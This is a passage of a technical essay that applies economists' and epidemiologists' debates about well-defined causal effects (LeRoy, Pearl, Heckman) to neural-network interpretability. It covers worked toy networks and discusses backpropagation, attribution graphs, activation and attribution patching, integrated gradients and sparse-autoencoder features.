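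The last row gives the same number as surgery without requiring any equation to fail, but it holds an internal variable, activities, fixed. Clarke allows this because changes in income and attitude can offset each other, whereas LeRoy allows only external variables to be held constant. In LeRoy's terms, policy and parental income are both confounders, and class size cannot change while both are constant, so his theory cannot isolate the effect of class size. Clarke's theory gives three answers, each with a description of how the extra pupil arrives. This is more useful to a school authority, which can compare the three changes with its own plan to see which one resembles it.

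The set of answers depends on which variables the model contains. An economist who left out activities and wrote attainment in terms of class size and the external variables would no longer get 0.5 as one of the answers. Adding an external variable can add an answer. In the earlier lumber market, the effect of price on quantity was −2 with demand conditions fixed and +1 with supply conditions fixed. Clarke's version of the market also includes the price of brick, which affects both buyers and producers. If a rise of 1 in the brick price leads buyers to want 2 more units of lumber at any price and producers to offer 1 unit less, the price of lumber rises by 1 and the quantity stays the same. The effect of price on quantity, with the other external variables fixed, is therefore zero.

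### Raising the third unit

In the three-unit example, $a_3 = x_1 + x_2$, so raising either input by one raises $a_3$ by one. Raising $x_1$ also raises $a_1$, and the output changes by $2 - 3 = -1$. Raising $x_2$ also raises $a_2$, and the output changes by $1 - 3 = -2$. Neither change equals the partial derivative with respect to $a_3$, which is $-3$.

The effect of $a_3$ is not implementation-neutral. It depends on which input changes $a_3$, because $x_1$ also affects the output through $a_1$, and $x_2$ through $a_2$. Both inputs are therefore confounders, but $a_3$ cannot change if both are held constant. The normal-workings condition allows two answers, −1 with $x_2$ fixed and −2 with $x_1$ fixed. It excludes −3, because no input changes $a_3$ without also changing $a_1$ or $a_2$.

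Changing both inputs at once complicates this. If $x_1$ rises by $t$ and $x_2$ by $1 - t$, then $a_3$ rises by one and the output changes by

$$-t - 2(1 - t) = t - 2$$

Since $t$ can be any number, so can the effect. At $t = -1$, the first input falls by 1, the second rises by 2, and the output does change by −3. But the activations change by (−1, 2, 1) instead of (0, 0, 1), and the contributions of the first two, −2 and +2, happen to cancel. Suppose the network had another unit, $u = 2a_1 + a_2$, and computed its output as $u - 3a_3$. This would not alter the output for any input, and the change at $t = -1$ would leave $u$ fixed. Under Clarke's theory, −3 would then count as the effect of $a_3$ with $u$ fixed, just as 0.5 counts as the effect of class size with activities fixed.

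The first unit is a different case, because only $x_1$ can change it. With $x_2$ constant, raising $a_1$ by one always changes the output by −1. This effect is still not implementation-neutral under LeRoy's path condition, because $x_1$ also reaches the output through $a_3$. The condition is right to exclude it, since otherwise a spare unit that copied $x_1$ and had no connection to the output would also get an effect of −1.

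A whole layer can meet the condition even when none of its units does. LeRoy states the condition for single variables, but the same reasoning applies to groups. In the three-unit example, every path from the inputs to the output passes through one of the three activations, so the output depends only on their values, whatever inputs produced them. In a language model, the corresponding group is the residual stream at all token positions after a given layer. A single entry of a residual stream vector will rarely meet the condition, because the tokens that influence it also influence the output through other paths.

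In medicine, total cholesterol closely resembles $a_3$. It includes both LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which is thought to protect against it, so the effect of raising the total depends on which part rises. *well defined interventions and causal variable choice* lists total cholesterol, obesity and race as typical examples of ambiguous interventions. It distinguishes cases where the effect is ill-defined from cases where the intervention is unsuitable for finding the effect. The analogy is imperfect because total cholesterol is only a sum that a laboratory reports, and the body responds to its parts. The network stores $a_3$ as a separate number and multiplies it by −3, so we can ask what effect $a_3$ has beyond the effects of its ingredients.

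### Manipulations that the model leaves out

Pearl thinks the definition of an effect should not depend on which changes can be made. In *Where is economic modelling today?* (2007), he answers Heckman's view that an effect is undefined within a model whose external variables cannot vary independently. He argues that even "a stupid robot" should be able to calculate the answer to any causal question from the model's equations alone, without the modeller having to find out whether someone can move the external variables separately. His argument applies equally to LeRoy.

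Besides the manufacturer who abandons a pricing rule, Pearl gives the example of a school programme that admits students according to their qualifications. He argues that an external variable could imitate the programme's closure only if it neutralised the admission rule.

LeRoy's theory has room for such a variable. He holds that an analyst can represent any conceivable intervention by adding an external "shift variable" to the model. For the school programme, one could multiply the admission rule by a switch that equals 1 while the programme runs and 0 after it closes. For the three-unit example, one could write

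$$a_3 = x_1 + x_2 + s$$

and set $s$ to zero for ordinary runs. Raising $s$ by one changes the output by −3 and leaves the other two activations alone. This is the effect of $a_3$ conditional on $x_1$ and $x_2$, and it equals the partial derivative. There are now three simple ways to raise $a_3$, with effects of −1, −2 and −3, so its effect is still not implementation-neutral.

With the shift variable, LeRoy's account is close to Pearl's, since surgery on $a_3$ gives the same −3. But an analyst who follows LeRoy has to include $s$ in the model before asking about it. This requirement is useful because an analyst who adds $s$ is claiming that something can move $a_3$ without moving the other units. That claim is true for a programmer who can change the numbers during a run, but false for a user who can only type prompts.

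Epidemiologists have had a similar argument about obesity. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that studies of obesity and mortality lack a well-defined question, since diet and exercise may bring a person to the same weight with different risks of death. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that his operation is "manipulation-neutral". The operation is a minimal, hypothetical change in obesity itself that leaves diet, exercise and everything else as they were. LeRoy's similar term, implementation neutrality, describes a property that only some relationships have, whereas Pearl's operation is neutral by definition because it ignores how real changes come about.

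Pearl supports this with the gas laws. Nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas, yet people speak sensibly about the effect of tyre pressure on how bumpy a ride is. The example is persuasive, but LeRoy could use it too. The effect is close to implementation-neutral, because the ride changes almost entirely through the pressure, whether a driver pumps in more air or the air warms up. In the three-unit example, however, the side effects are large enough to turn −3 into −1.

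*On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019) gives a practical reason to want the effect of a change that nobody can make. Suppose several diets lower cholesterol, each with its own side effects. The effect of an ideal change in cholesterol limits how much of any diet's benefit can come through cholesterol. If a diet does better than this, the extra benefit must come from its side effects. The −3 for $a_3$ has a similar use. The effect of raising $x_1$ is −3 plus a side effect of +2 through $a_1$, and the effect of raising $x_2$ is −3 plus one of +1 through $a_2$.

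Pearl also argues that if the ideal effect is zero, there is no point in looking for better ways to change the cause. If smoking had no effect on cancer, he writes, raising cigarette taxes would not reduce cancer rates. His argument depends on the tax affecting cancer only through smoking, but inputs to a network rarely act through only one unit. With the weights (0, −1, −1), the ideal effect of $a_1$ is zero, but raising $a_1$ by raising $x_1$ still changes the output by −1.

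### Nonlinear systems

LeRoy's analysis assumes that the equations are linear and that the variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones. He leaves open how far the analysis extends to variables that determine each other, so it does not cover the lumber market, which economists often use as an example. A network that passes numbers forward from layer to layer satisfies the ordering assumption but not the linearity assumption, because most of its layers are nonlinear.

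According to LeRoy, expecting the effect of one variable on another to be a single constant assumes that the relationship is linear. He gives the example of a variable that equals 1 when the product $X_1x_2x_3$ is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1, raising $X_1$ from −1 to 1 changes the variable from 0 to 1. If $x_3$ is −1 instead, the same rise changes it from 1 to 0. The effect of $X_1$ therefore depends on its values before and after the change and on the values of the other two variables.

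When a model has both linear and nonlinear equations, LeRoy's results still apply to the coefficients in the linear ones. For example, if a patient's outcome depends linearly on whether they get a drug, the drug's coefficient keeps its meaning even if the doctor follows a complicated rule in deciding who gets it. The last step of many networks is also linear, so the results apply to the weights on the activations just before it. LeRoy says nonlinear equations need a separate analysis, which he does not provide.

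Some of his theory carries over anyway. If every path from the external causes of $y_1$ to $y_2$ passes through $y_1$, then $y_2$ is some function $g(y_1, o)$, where $o$ stands for external variables that do not affect $y_1$. When $y_1$ moves from $p$ to $p'$, the change in $y_2$ is

$$g(p', o) - g(p, o)$$

This is the same however the change in $y_1$ came about, although it depends on $p$, $p'$ and $o$, so no single coefficient describes it. Pearl gives a version of this for averages. If an intervention $I$ affects $Y$ only through $X$, and the chance influences on $X$ and $Y$ are independent, then

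$$E[Y \mid do(I)] = \sum_x P(x \mid do(I))\; E[Y \mid do(x)]$$

Here $do$ marks a variable that someone has set, so the formula averages the effects of the values of $X$ that the intervention is likely to produce.

If other paths exist, a nonlinearity can hide them. Suppose the three-unit network adds 4 to its output and applies ReLU. With both inputs at 1, the result is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-3 + 4) = 1$, and raising $a_3$ changes it as follows:

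| Rise in $a_3$ | Through $x_1$ | Through $x_2$ | Through $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The smaller steps show that the effect depends on how $a_3$ changes. A rise of one has the same effect each time because the result cannot fall below zero, so a researcher who tried only that rise might conclude that how $a_3$ changes does not matter.

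## What backpropagation holds fixed, and how well it predicts interventions

The shift variable $s$ in $a_3 = x_1 + x_2 + s$ also describes what backpropagation computes. The derivative that a backward pass gives for an activation is the rate at which the output changes when someone adds a small amount to that activation during the run. The input, the activations in earlier layers, and the other activations in the same layer stay fixed because they don't depend on the addition, while everything that depends on it changes.

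Write $h$ for the list of activations in one layer and $R$ for the part of the network that comes after it, so that the output is $F = R(h)$. The gradient at activation $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial h_i}$$

The gradient holds the other entries of $h$ fixed, because they are arguments of $R$, but includes the response of the later layers, which are inside $R$. It is therefore a partial derivative within the activation's own layer and a total derivative through the later layers.

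Suppose the three-unit network computes $u = 2a_1 + a_2$ in a second layer and then $y = u - 3a_3$. Backpropagation gives 2 for $a_1$, because it lets $u$ change with $a_1$ while $a_2$ and $a_3$ stay fixed. If $u$ stayed fixed too, raising $a_1$ would have no effect, because $a_1$ does not appear in the formula for $y$. Raising $a_1$ through $x_1$ has an effect of −1, because $a_3$ also changes.

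Scores from different layers overlap because later layers respond to changes in earlier ones. With both inputs at 1, gradient times activation gives 2, 1 and −6 for the three units in the first layer, which add up to the output of −3. The score for $u$ is 3, which also adds up to −3 with the −6 for $a_3$. Adding the scores of all four units gives 0, because this counts the contribution through $u$ twice. A ranked list that mixes layers has the same problem, since an early unit's high score may come from its effect on a later unit on the same list.

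In a language model, each layer has a vector for every token position. The gradient with respect to one entry of a vector holds the rest of that vector fixed, along with the vectors at all other positions in the layer. Researchers often want a gradient for an attention head, one of several parallel parts of an attention block that each copy information between positions in their own way. The gradient at a head's output holds fixed the other heads in the block and the contents of the residual stream that bypass the block. The next feed-forward block and all later layers respond to the change in the head's output.

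### Stopping the gradient to isolate direct effects

In the earlier bodybuilder example, each unit of gym activity adds 3 units of muscle directly and 8 more through extra protein. If a program computed these quantities, backpropagation from muscle to gym activity would give the total effect, 11. To get the direct effect, 3, a programmer can apply a stop-gradient to protein, which keeps protein's value the same but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant.

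Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use stop-gradients to trace how the parts of a small language model affect one another. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. They split each of its weight matrices into a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents, each of which reads the incoming vector along one direction and writes along another. The amount that a subcomponent reads is its activation. The attribution from a subcomponent $c'$ to a later one $c$ is

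$$\text{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\; g_{c'}$$

The asterisk means that the gradient stops at every subcomponent other than the source. The last factor, $g_{c'}$, is an estimate of whether the source matters on this input, and is near zero if removing the source would not affect the output. The rest is gradient times activation. The residual stream lets a subcomponent act directly on much later layers, so looking only at neighbouring layers would miss some direct effects. The formula includes these long-range effects and excludes any that pass through another subcomponent.

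One of their prompts is about a princess who lost her crown. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The largest positive attribution to "her" comes from a subcomponent in the last attention block, which seems to carry the information that a princess is female. When they removed this subcomponent, "his" became the top prediction, so here the attribution and the intervention agreed. The second largest attribution comes from a feed-forward subcomponent that responds to the verb and favours pronouns in general.

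Bushnaq and colleagues point out that such a graph is an incomplete explanation. It records how strongly one part affected another on a particular prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could use the graph alone to compute the model's output.

### Freezing attention

Anthropic's attribution graphs freeze more of the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the feed-forward blocks with transcoders, networks of sparse features trained to reproduce what those blocks write to the residual stream. For each prompt, they add corrections so that the replacement exactly matches the original model's outputs. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each position reads from every other, and the denominators that rescale vectors between blocks, both at their values on that prompt.

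Every connection from one feature to the next is then linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of the target's input with respect to the source's activation, with stop-gradients on all the nonlinear parts in between. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, before the feature applies its own threshold. There is no approximation error from curvature, because Ameisen and colleagues have removed the curvature between features.

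The price is that the graph describes the frozen model. Let an attention head read the value $v_k$ from position $k$ with weight $p_k$, and let $f$ be the activation of some earlier feature. The full derivative of the head's output is

$$\frac{d}{df}\sum_k p_k v_k = \sum_k p_k \frac{dv_k}{df} + \sum_k v_k \frac{dp_k}{df}$$

Freezing attention keeps the first sum, which describes how the feature changes the information the head moves, but drops the second, which describes how the feature changes where the head reads from. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms, so they also perturbed features in the original model. The results were generally qualitatively consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

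For some prompts, the second sum is the important one. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) return to a prompt that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer "Sally". That edge shows that the model copied the name, but not why it attended to that position. Kamath and colleagues write that this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts.

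Their extension also breaks down the attention scores. Before the final step that turns scores into weights, each score is a product of two vectors, one from each position, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features. For the heads that copy "Sally", the important pairs involved features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features in those heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

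To get this result, they had to alter roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that when one head stops reading from a token, heads in later layers start reading from it and compensate. If so, the frozen experiment is still informative about what the altered heads do by themselves, but it overstates how much disabling them would change the running model's prediction.

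### Activation patching and its linear estimate

Activation patching measures the effect of overwriting an activation. A researcher starts with two inputs that differ in a controlled way. In a common test, one input might be "Mary and John went out and John gave a drink to", which "Mary" correctly completes, while the other swaps the names. The researcher runs the model on the first sentence and stores its activations, then runs it on the second, replacing one activation with its stored value and letting the model compute everything that follows. The effect is the change in some measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the right name.

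Call that measure $M$, the activation in the second run $a$, and the difference between the two values $\delta$. The patching effect is

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

Patching and the gradient both hold fixed the input to the second run, the earlier layers and the other activations at the same stage. But patching makes the whole change from $a$ to $a + \delta$, while the gradient describes an infinitesimal one.

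Each patch needs its own run. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing every head on one pair of sentences takes 1,024 runs, and testing every feed-forward neuron would take over 450,000. In 2023 Neel Nanda proposed a cheaper estimate, attribution patching. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive it from the Taylor expansion

$$M(a + \delta) = M(a) + \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta + \cdots$$

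where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation. Moving $M(a)$ to the left and dropping all but the first-order term gives

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M \cdot \delta$$

Two forward runs give $\delta$ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Gradient times activation is the same estimate with the new value set to zero and the sign reversed.

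In the three-unit example, we can patch values from a run with both inputs at 0 into a run with both at 1. Setting $a_3$ to 0 instead of 2 changes the output from −3 to 3, an effect of +6. The estimate is $-3 \times (0 - 2) = 6$, which is exact because the output is linear in the activations. The effects for $a_1$ and $a_2$ are −2 and −1, and the three effects add up to 3, the effect of switching both inputs from 1 to 0. No input produces the patched state (1, 1, 0), and how realistic such states are is a separate question.

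In a real model, the neglected terms can be large. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's share is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the difference between their scores. At $s = 6$ the share is 0.998 and its slope is about 0.0025. If patching changes $s$ to −6, the share falls by 0.995, but the linear estimate of the fall is only about 0.03. The estimate is too small because the head is saturated, meaning that the curve is nearly flat at $s = 6$. Flatness is also why gradient times activation gives a score of zero in the earlier ReLU example. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that saturation affects their attributions too, which will tend to underestimate the effect of removing a part that acts through a saturated head.

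Zhang and Wang credit a 2024 paper on a method called AtP* with describing two such failures. In one, the old and new values of an activation lie in regions where the function behaves differently, as in the attention example. In the other, positive and negative effects nearly cancel, so a small error in either can be larger than the net effect. A later method, GIM, deals with a bias caused by the redistribution of attention. The weights must add up to one, so reducing attention to one token increases attention to others.

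This last problem comes partly from changing one token at a time. If two tokens carry the same information, attention that leaves one goes to the other and the head's output hardly changes. Both tokens get low scores, although the head needs at least one of them. Patching the attention score for a single token would have an equally small effect, so the gradient predicts that patch correctly.

### Averaging gradients along a path

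Integrated gradients can remove the error from curvature. Move one activation gradually from its old value to its new one, keep the earlier layers and the rest of its own layer fixed, and average the gradient along the way. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$\int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta) \cdot \delta \; dt = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

With enough steps, the result is the patching effect itself. In the attention example it recovers the full 0.995.

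Conductance, which dates from 2018, follows a path of inputs instead. It belongs to a class that Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, call path methods, which multiply a gradient by the rate at which the variable changes and integrate along a curve. The input moves in a straight line from a baseline to its actual value, and the activations move with it. With $\alpha$ for the position along the line, the score for unit $j$ is

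$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\, \frac{da_j}{d\alpha}\; d\alpha$$

By the chain rule, the scores for a whole layer add up to the change in the output. If the inputs are continuous, every activation pattern along the way comes from some input, which might seem to answer the objection about unreachable states.

In the three-unit example, as both inputs move from 0 to 1, the activations at position $\alpha$ are $(\alpha, \alpha, 2\alpha)$, so they change at rates 1, 1 and 2. The shares are 2, 1 and −6 with the weights (2, 1, −3), and 0, −1 and −2 with the weights (0, −1, −1). These match the earlier gradient-times-activation scores. The path stays in the plane of reachable patterns, but each share contains a partial derivative that describes a move off the plane, so the two networks get different shares even though they behave alike.

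Integrated gradients for the inputs do not have this problem in the example. Both networks compute $-x_1 - 2x_2$, so the scores are −1 and −2 in each. Sundararajan and colleagues made implementation invariance one of their axioms, which requires that networks computing the same function get the same scores. Conductance cannot satisfy this axiom for internal units, and probably should not, because it is meant to describe what happens inside a particular network.

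The axioms also allow more methods than Sundararajan and colleagues thought. They claimed, based on a cost-sharing theorem, that only path methods satisfy a certain group of the axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues interpret this as a claim about averages over paths that never double back, and show that it is false for neural networks. The theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises, but a network's output can fall as an input increases, so methods with paths that double back satisfy the axioms too. Lundstrom and colleagues restore a version of the result by adding another axiom.

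The name "integrated gradients" covers more than one calculation. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) averages a component's gradient over points on the line between two inputs and multiplies the average by the total difference in the component's activation. This matches conductance only when the activation changes at a steady rate or the gradient stays constant. If a unit computes $u = x^2$, the output is $u^2$, and $x$ goes from 0 to 1, conductance gives 1, the change in the output. The *Matryoshka Attribution* calculation gives $\int_0^1 2x^2\,dx = 2/3$.

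### Whether the scores are causal

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) argues that integrated gradients have an "unambiguous causal interpretation", because each partial derivative in the formula is, by definition, the effect per unit change of raising one neuron very slightly with the others held fixed. A neuron's score is therefore the average of these effects along the line from the baseline to the input, multiplied by the change in the neuron's value.

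They contrast this with probing, in which a researcher trains a small model to read information from a network's activations. In one of their examples, a network adds three numbers. One unit holds the sum of the first two and another holds the third, but the output depends only on a separate unit that holds the complete sum. A probe would recover the partial sum perfectly from the first unit. Integrated gradients would correctly give that unit a score of zero, because changing it doesn't affect the output.

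This argument refutes the view that gradients are merely correlations, because the score averages the effects of surgical interventions. But it settles less than the word "unambiguous" suggests, since raising a unit while the others stay fixed is only one way the unit can rise. Geiger and colleagues call the quantity an average effect of increasing a neuron, which a reader could easily take to include increases caused by a different input.

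Geiger and colleagues see a limitation in reducing a unit's role to one number. In a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2, one unit holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2. Both units get a score of 7, although they depend on different inputs. Geiger and colleagues prefer to swap activations between runs and compare the results with the predictions of a simple causal model. They tried both swapping and integrated gradients on BERT, an older language model, after training it on a logic task. The places where swapping had the predicted effect also had high integrated-gradient scores.

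### How close the estimates come

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with activation patching on 14 combinations of model and task. The models ranged from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to Gemma 2 9B. The tasks were the name test described above, recalling facts, and completing a number so that it exceeds an earlier one. For each combination, they averaged the error of the estimates over the five components with the largest patching effects, then divided by the range of true effects. The resulting errors ran from 7% to 69%.

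The estimate's error depends on how the final output curves as the change passes through the rest of the network. The local curvature, which is the second derivative of the patched neuron's activation function, is a poor guide to this. In three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the network-level curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and had almost no correlation with it ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with local curvature gave errors above 750%, far larger than those of the uncorrected estimates.

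They therefore add the second-order term for the whole network:

$$\hat\Delta_2 = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

The Hessian $H$ is too large to compute in full for most components, but a second backward pass that differentiates the scalar $\nabla M \cdot \delta$ gives $H\delta$ directly. For example, if $M = a^3$ and patching moves $a$ from 1 to 2, the true effect is 7, the linear estimate is 3, and the second-order estimate is 6. Splitting the change into two equal steps and applying the second-order correction to each gives 6.75, and five steps give 6.96. The error falls with the square of the number of steps.

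A single correction can also overshoot. For $M = 1 - e^{-a}$, moving $a$ from 0 to 4 has a true effect of 0.98. The linear estimate is 4 and the second-order estimate is −4, which has the wrong sign and a larger error. Zhang and Wang saw a similar reversal in Pythia-410M, where one correction more than doubled the error on the name task. Some of their results, as percentages, are:

| Model and task | Linear estimate | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
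|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

The first three rows clearly support the theory. The last three are harder to explain, because both methods level off at almost the same nonzero error, when with enough steps they should converge on the patching effect. This suggests that something besides curvature separates the estimates from the measured effects in these cases, and more steps of the same kind may not help much.

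According to Zhang and Wang, the correction takes two backward passes for each head and prompt, whereas patching a head takes one forward run. Patching may therefore be simpler for a researcher with a short list of doubtful heads. The correction is more useful for explaining where the errors come from.

It also gives a warning sign. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the linear estimate:

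$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

Curvature should matter little when the score is near zero, but it could cancel or double the estimate when the score is near 1. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its score was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

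Arora and colleagues found that how closely gradient methods agree with a learned ranking of components depends on the type of component. They learn the ranking by training. Each training step randomly chooses how many components to leave unchanged, moves the rest towards their values from another input, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer. On a benchmark of 12 combinations of model and task, the weaker gradient methods gave rankings similar to the learned ones for attention heads but clearly different for feed-forward blocks. Patching one component at a time gave rankings close to the learned ones. This is indirect evidence that low-compute gradient scores are least reliable for feed-forward blocks.

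Agreement can also vary between models that do similar jobs. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and patched the outputs of attention blocks in the part of each model that generates movements. They first ran attribution patching on 10,000 recorded moments from robot tasks, then checked selected layers with activation patching.

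Attribution patching and activation patching had a correlation of 0.946 for GR00T N1.7. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero ($p = 0.49$). Rank correlations were similar. The worst disagreement in π0.5 concerned directions. In activation patching, restoring the activation from the correct instruction substantially reduced the model's error in several layers where attribution patching predicted almost no effect or a slight increase in error. A researcher who relied on the gradient would have missed some of the layers where directions matter most.

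Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that a threshold or saturation may be responsible, and that errors build up over the many nonlinear steps between an early layer and the output. The two models differ in how instructions reach the movement generator and in other ways, so the comparison does not show which difference matters. Leaving out the direction swaps raised the rank correlation for π0.5 only to 0.251. A gradient method validated on one model may not work on another.

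### Exact estimates of a different effect

All these tests treat the effect measured by activation patching as the correct answer. An estimate can fail by missing that effect, which better mathematics can often fix. It can also fail by matching that effect exactly when the claim is about a different one. Reducing the first error doesn't correct the second, and may move the estimate further from the effect the claim is about.

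Let the three-unit network square its result, so that its output is $y^2$. With both inputs at 1, the output is 9. The table shows how much the output changes when $a_3$ rises by one, for both sets of weights:

| How $a_3$ rises, or how one estimates the effect | Weights (2, 1, −3) | Weights (0, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate | 18 | 6 |
| Estimate with the second-order term | 27 | 7 |
| Overwriting $a_3$ | 27 | 7 |
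| Raising $x_1$ | 7 | 7 |
| Raising $x_2$ | 16 | 16 |

The second-order term makes the estimate exact for both networks. With the first set of weights, it moves the estimate from 18 to 27, further from the effects of raising either input. With those weights, the term therefore improves the prediction of what happens when $a_3$ is overwritten but worsens the prediction of what the network would do if a different input raised $a_3$.

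Zhang and Wang's comparison with GIM is an example from real models. GIM changes the rules of backpropagation so that its scores identify sets of connections that together reproduce a model's behaviour. On 12 of 13 tasks, it was significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching at estimating the effect of changing one component. Zhang and Wang do not count this against GIM, because it was designed for a different purpose. Their own correction estimates the effect of patching each component separately, so it leaves out the interaction between components that are patched together.

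The warning sign for curvature cannot detect this kind of mismatch. The original three-unit network has no curvature, so $\tilde R$ is zero for every unit. The +2 for $a_1$ and the −1 that comes from raising $x_1$ are both already exact, so refining the gradient cannot bring them closer together.

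## Setting an activation directly: what it shows

Overwriting an activation is surgery in Pearl's sense. It leaves every other function in the network unchanged, so Heckman's worry that surgery might alter the other equations does not apply. The worry can apply in economics, where a government that fixes the price of lumber may change how buyers and producers behave.

Cartwright's objection that a part may have no separate cause doesn't apply here, because the programmer can supply one for any activation. A language model's use of the same weights at every token position isn't a problem either, because overwriting an activation at one position doesn't change the weights. The weights stay the same throughout a run, so later layers don't adapt to the change the way people adapt to a new policy.

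Zhang and colleagues write that such interventions provide "definitive evidence that a component is a functional driver" of the output, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes activation patching as a way to make "definitive causal claims". These claims are right about the altered run. The two runs are identical until the activation is overwritten, so if the output changes, the overwritten activation caused the change. It is less clear what this implies about ordinary runs.

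Take the network with weights (0, −1, −1) and add one more term:

$$y = -a_2 - a_3 + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a_1 + a_2 - a_3 - \tfrac12\big)$$

On every input, $a_1 + a_2 - a_3$ is zero, so the ReLU receives −½ and returns zero. Deleting the whole term, and $a_1$ with it, would not change the output on any input. Yet when both inputs are 1, overwriting $a_1$ with 2 raises the ReLU's input to ½ and the output from −3 to 2. Patching therefore shows a large effect for a unit that contributes nothing on any input. The gradient for $a_1$ at this point is zero, so here it is a better guide than patching to how the network normally works.

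### Variables tied by definition

Overwriting works for activations because the network stores each one as a separate number. A feature is different. A sparse autoencoder calculates it from an activation vector $h$, typically as

$$f(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ is the direction that the autoencoder reads and $b$ is a constant. The model itself uses only $h$. Nobody can change $f$ while $h$ stays the same, so setting a feature means changing the vector, and many changes would do. If the feature is active, any change $\delta$ with $w \cdot \delta = 1$ raises it by one. For a vector with 4,096 entries, that condition leaves 4,095 dimensions to choose from.

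Suppose $h$ has two entries, $f = h_1 + h_2$, and the later layers compute $5h_1 - 2h_2$. Raising $f$ by one through $h_1$ raises the output by 5, while raising it through $h_2$ lowers the output by 2. Splitting the rise equally raises the output by 1.5. Researchers usually raise $f$ by adding the direction that the autoencoder uses to rebuild $h$. This makes the experiment well defined, but the direction is still a choice. To first order, every direction that raises $f$ by one changes the output by the same amount only if the gradient of the output with respect to $h$ is a multiple of $w$, which means that the output responds to $h$ only through $f$.

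Total cholesterol, the sum of HDL and LDL, raises the same problem. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate it with these hypothetical figures:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Setting the total to medium therefore gives a probability of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on the method. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently. Among people who already have a medium total, the probability is about 0.61, which neither manipulation gives.

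Spirtes and Scheines consider how a researcher should answer when asked for the effect of a medium total. The researcher could give the whole range of possible values, average over it using prior probabilities, or say that they can't tell. It would be misleading to report one possible value as though it were the only one, and they point out that a randomised trial would do this. The trial's results wouldn't show that a different diet or drug could have given a different figure. An experiment that always raises a feature by adding the same direction has the same weakness.

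The ambiguity does not always matter. Spirtes and Scheines change the figures so that both ways of reaching a medium total give a 0.3 probability of heart disease. The manipulation is still ambiguous, but its effect on heart disease is now definite. The probability of another disease, which depends only on HDL, is still either 0.2 or 0.9. A researcher could similarly test a feature by raising it in several ways and checking whether the output changes by the same amount, though agreement for one output would not guarantee agreement for another.

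*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) would require the researcher to say how a summary variable is set to each value at the lower level. For instance, setting a thermometer's reading could mean holding a lighter next to it or taping the needle in place. If doctors only ever change total cholesterol through a few diets with similar effects on HDL and LDL, a model with only the total may be accurate enough, but its error grows if any diet is allowed.

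### Independent fixability

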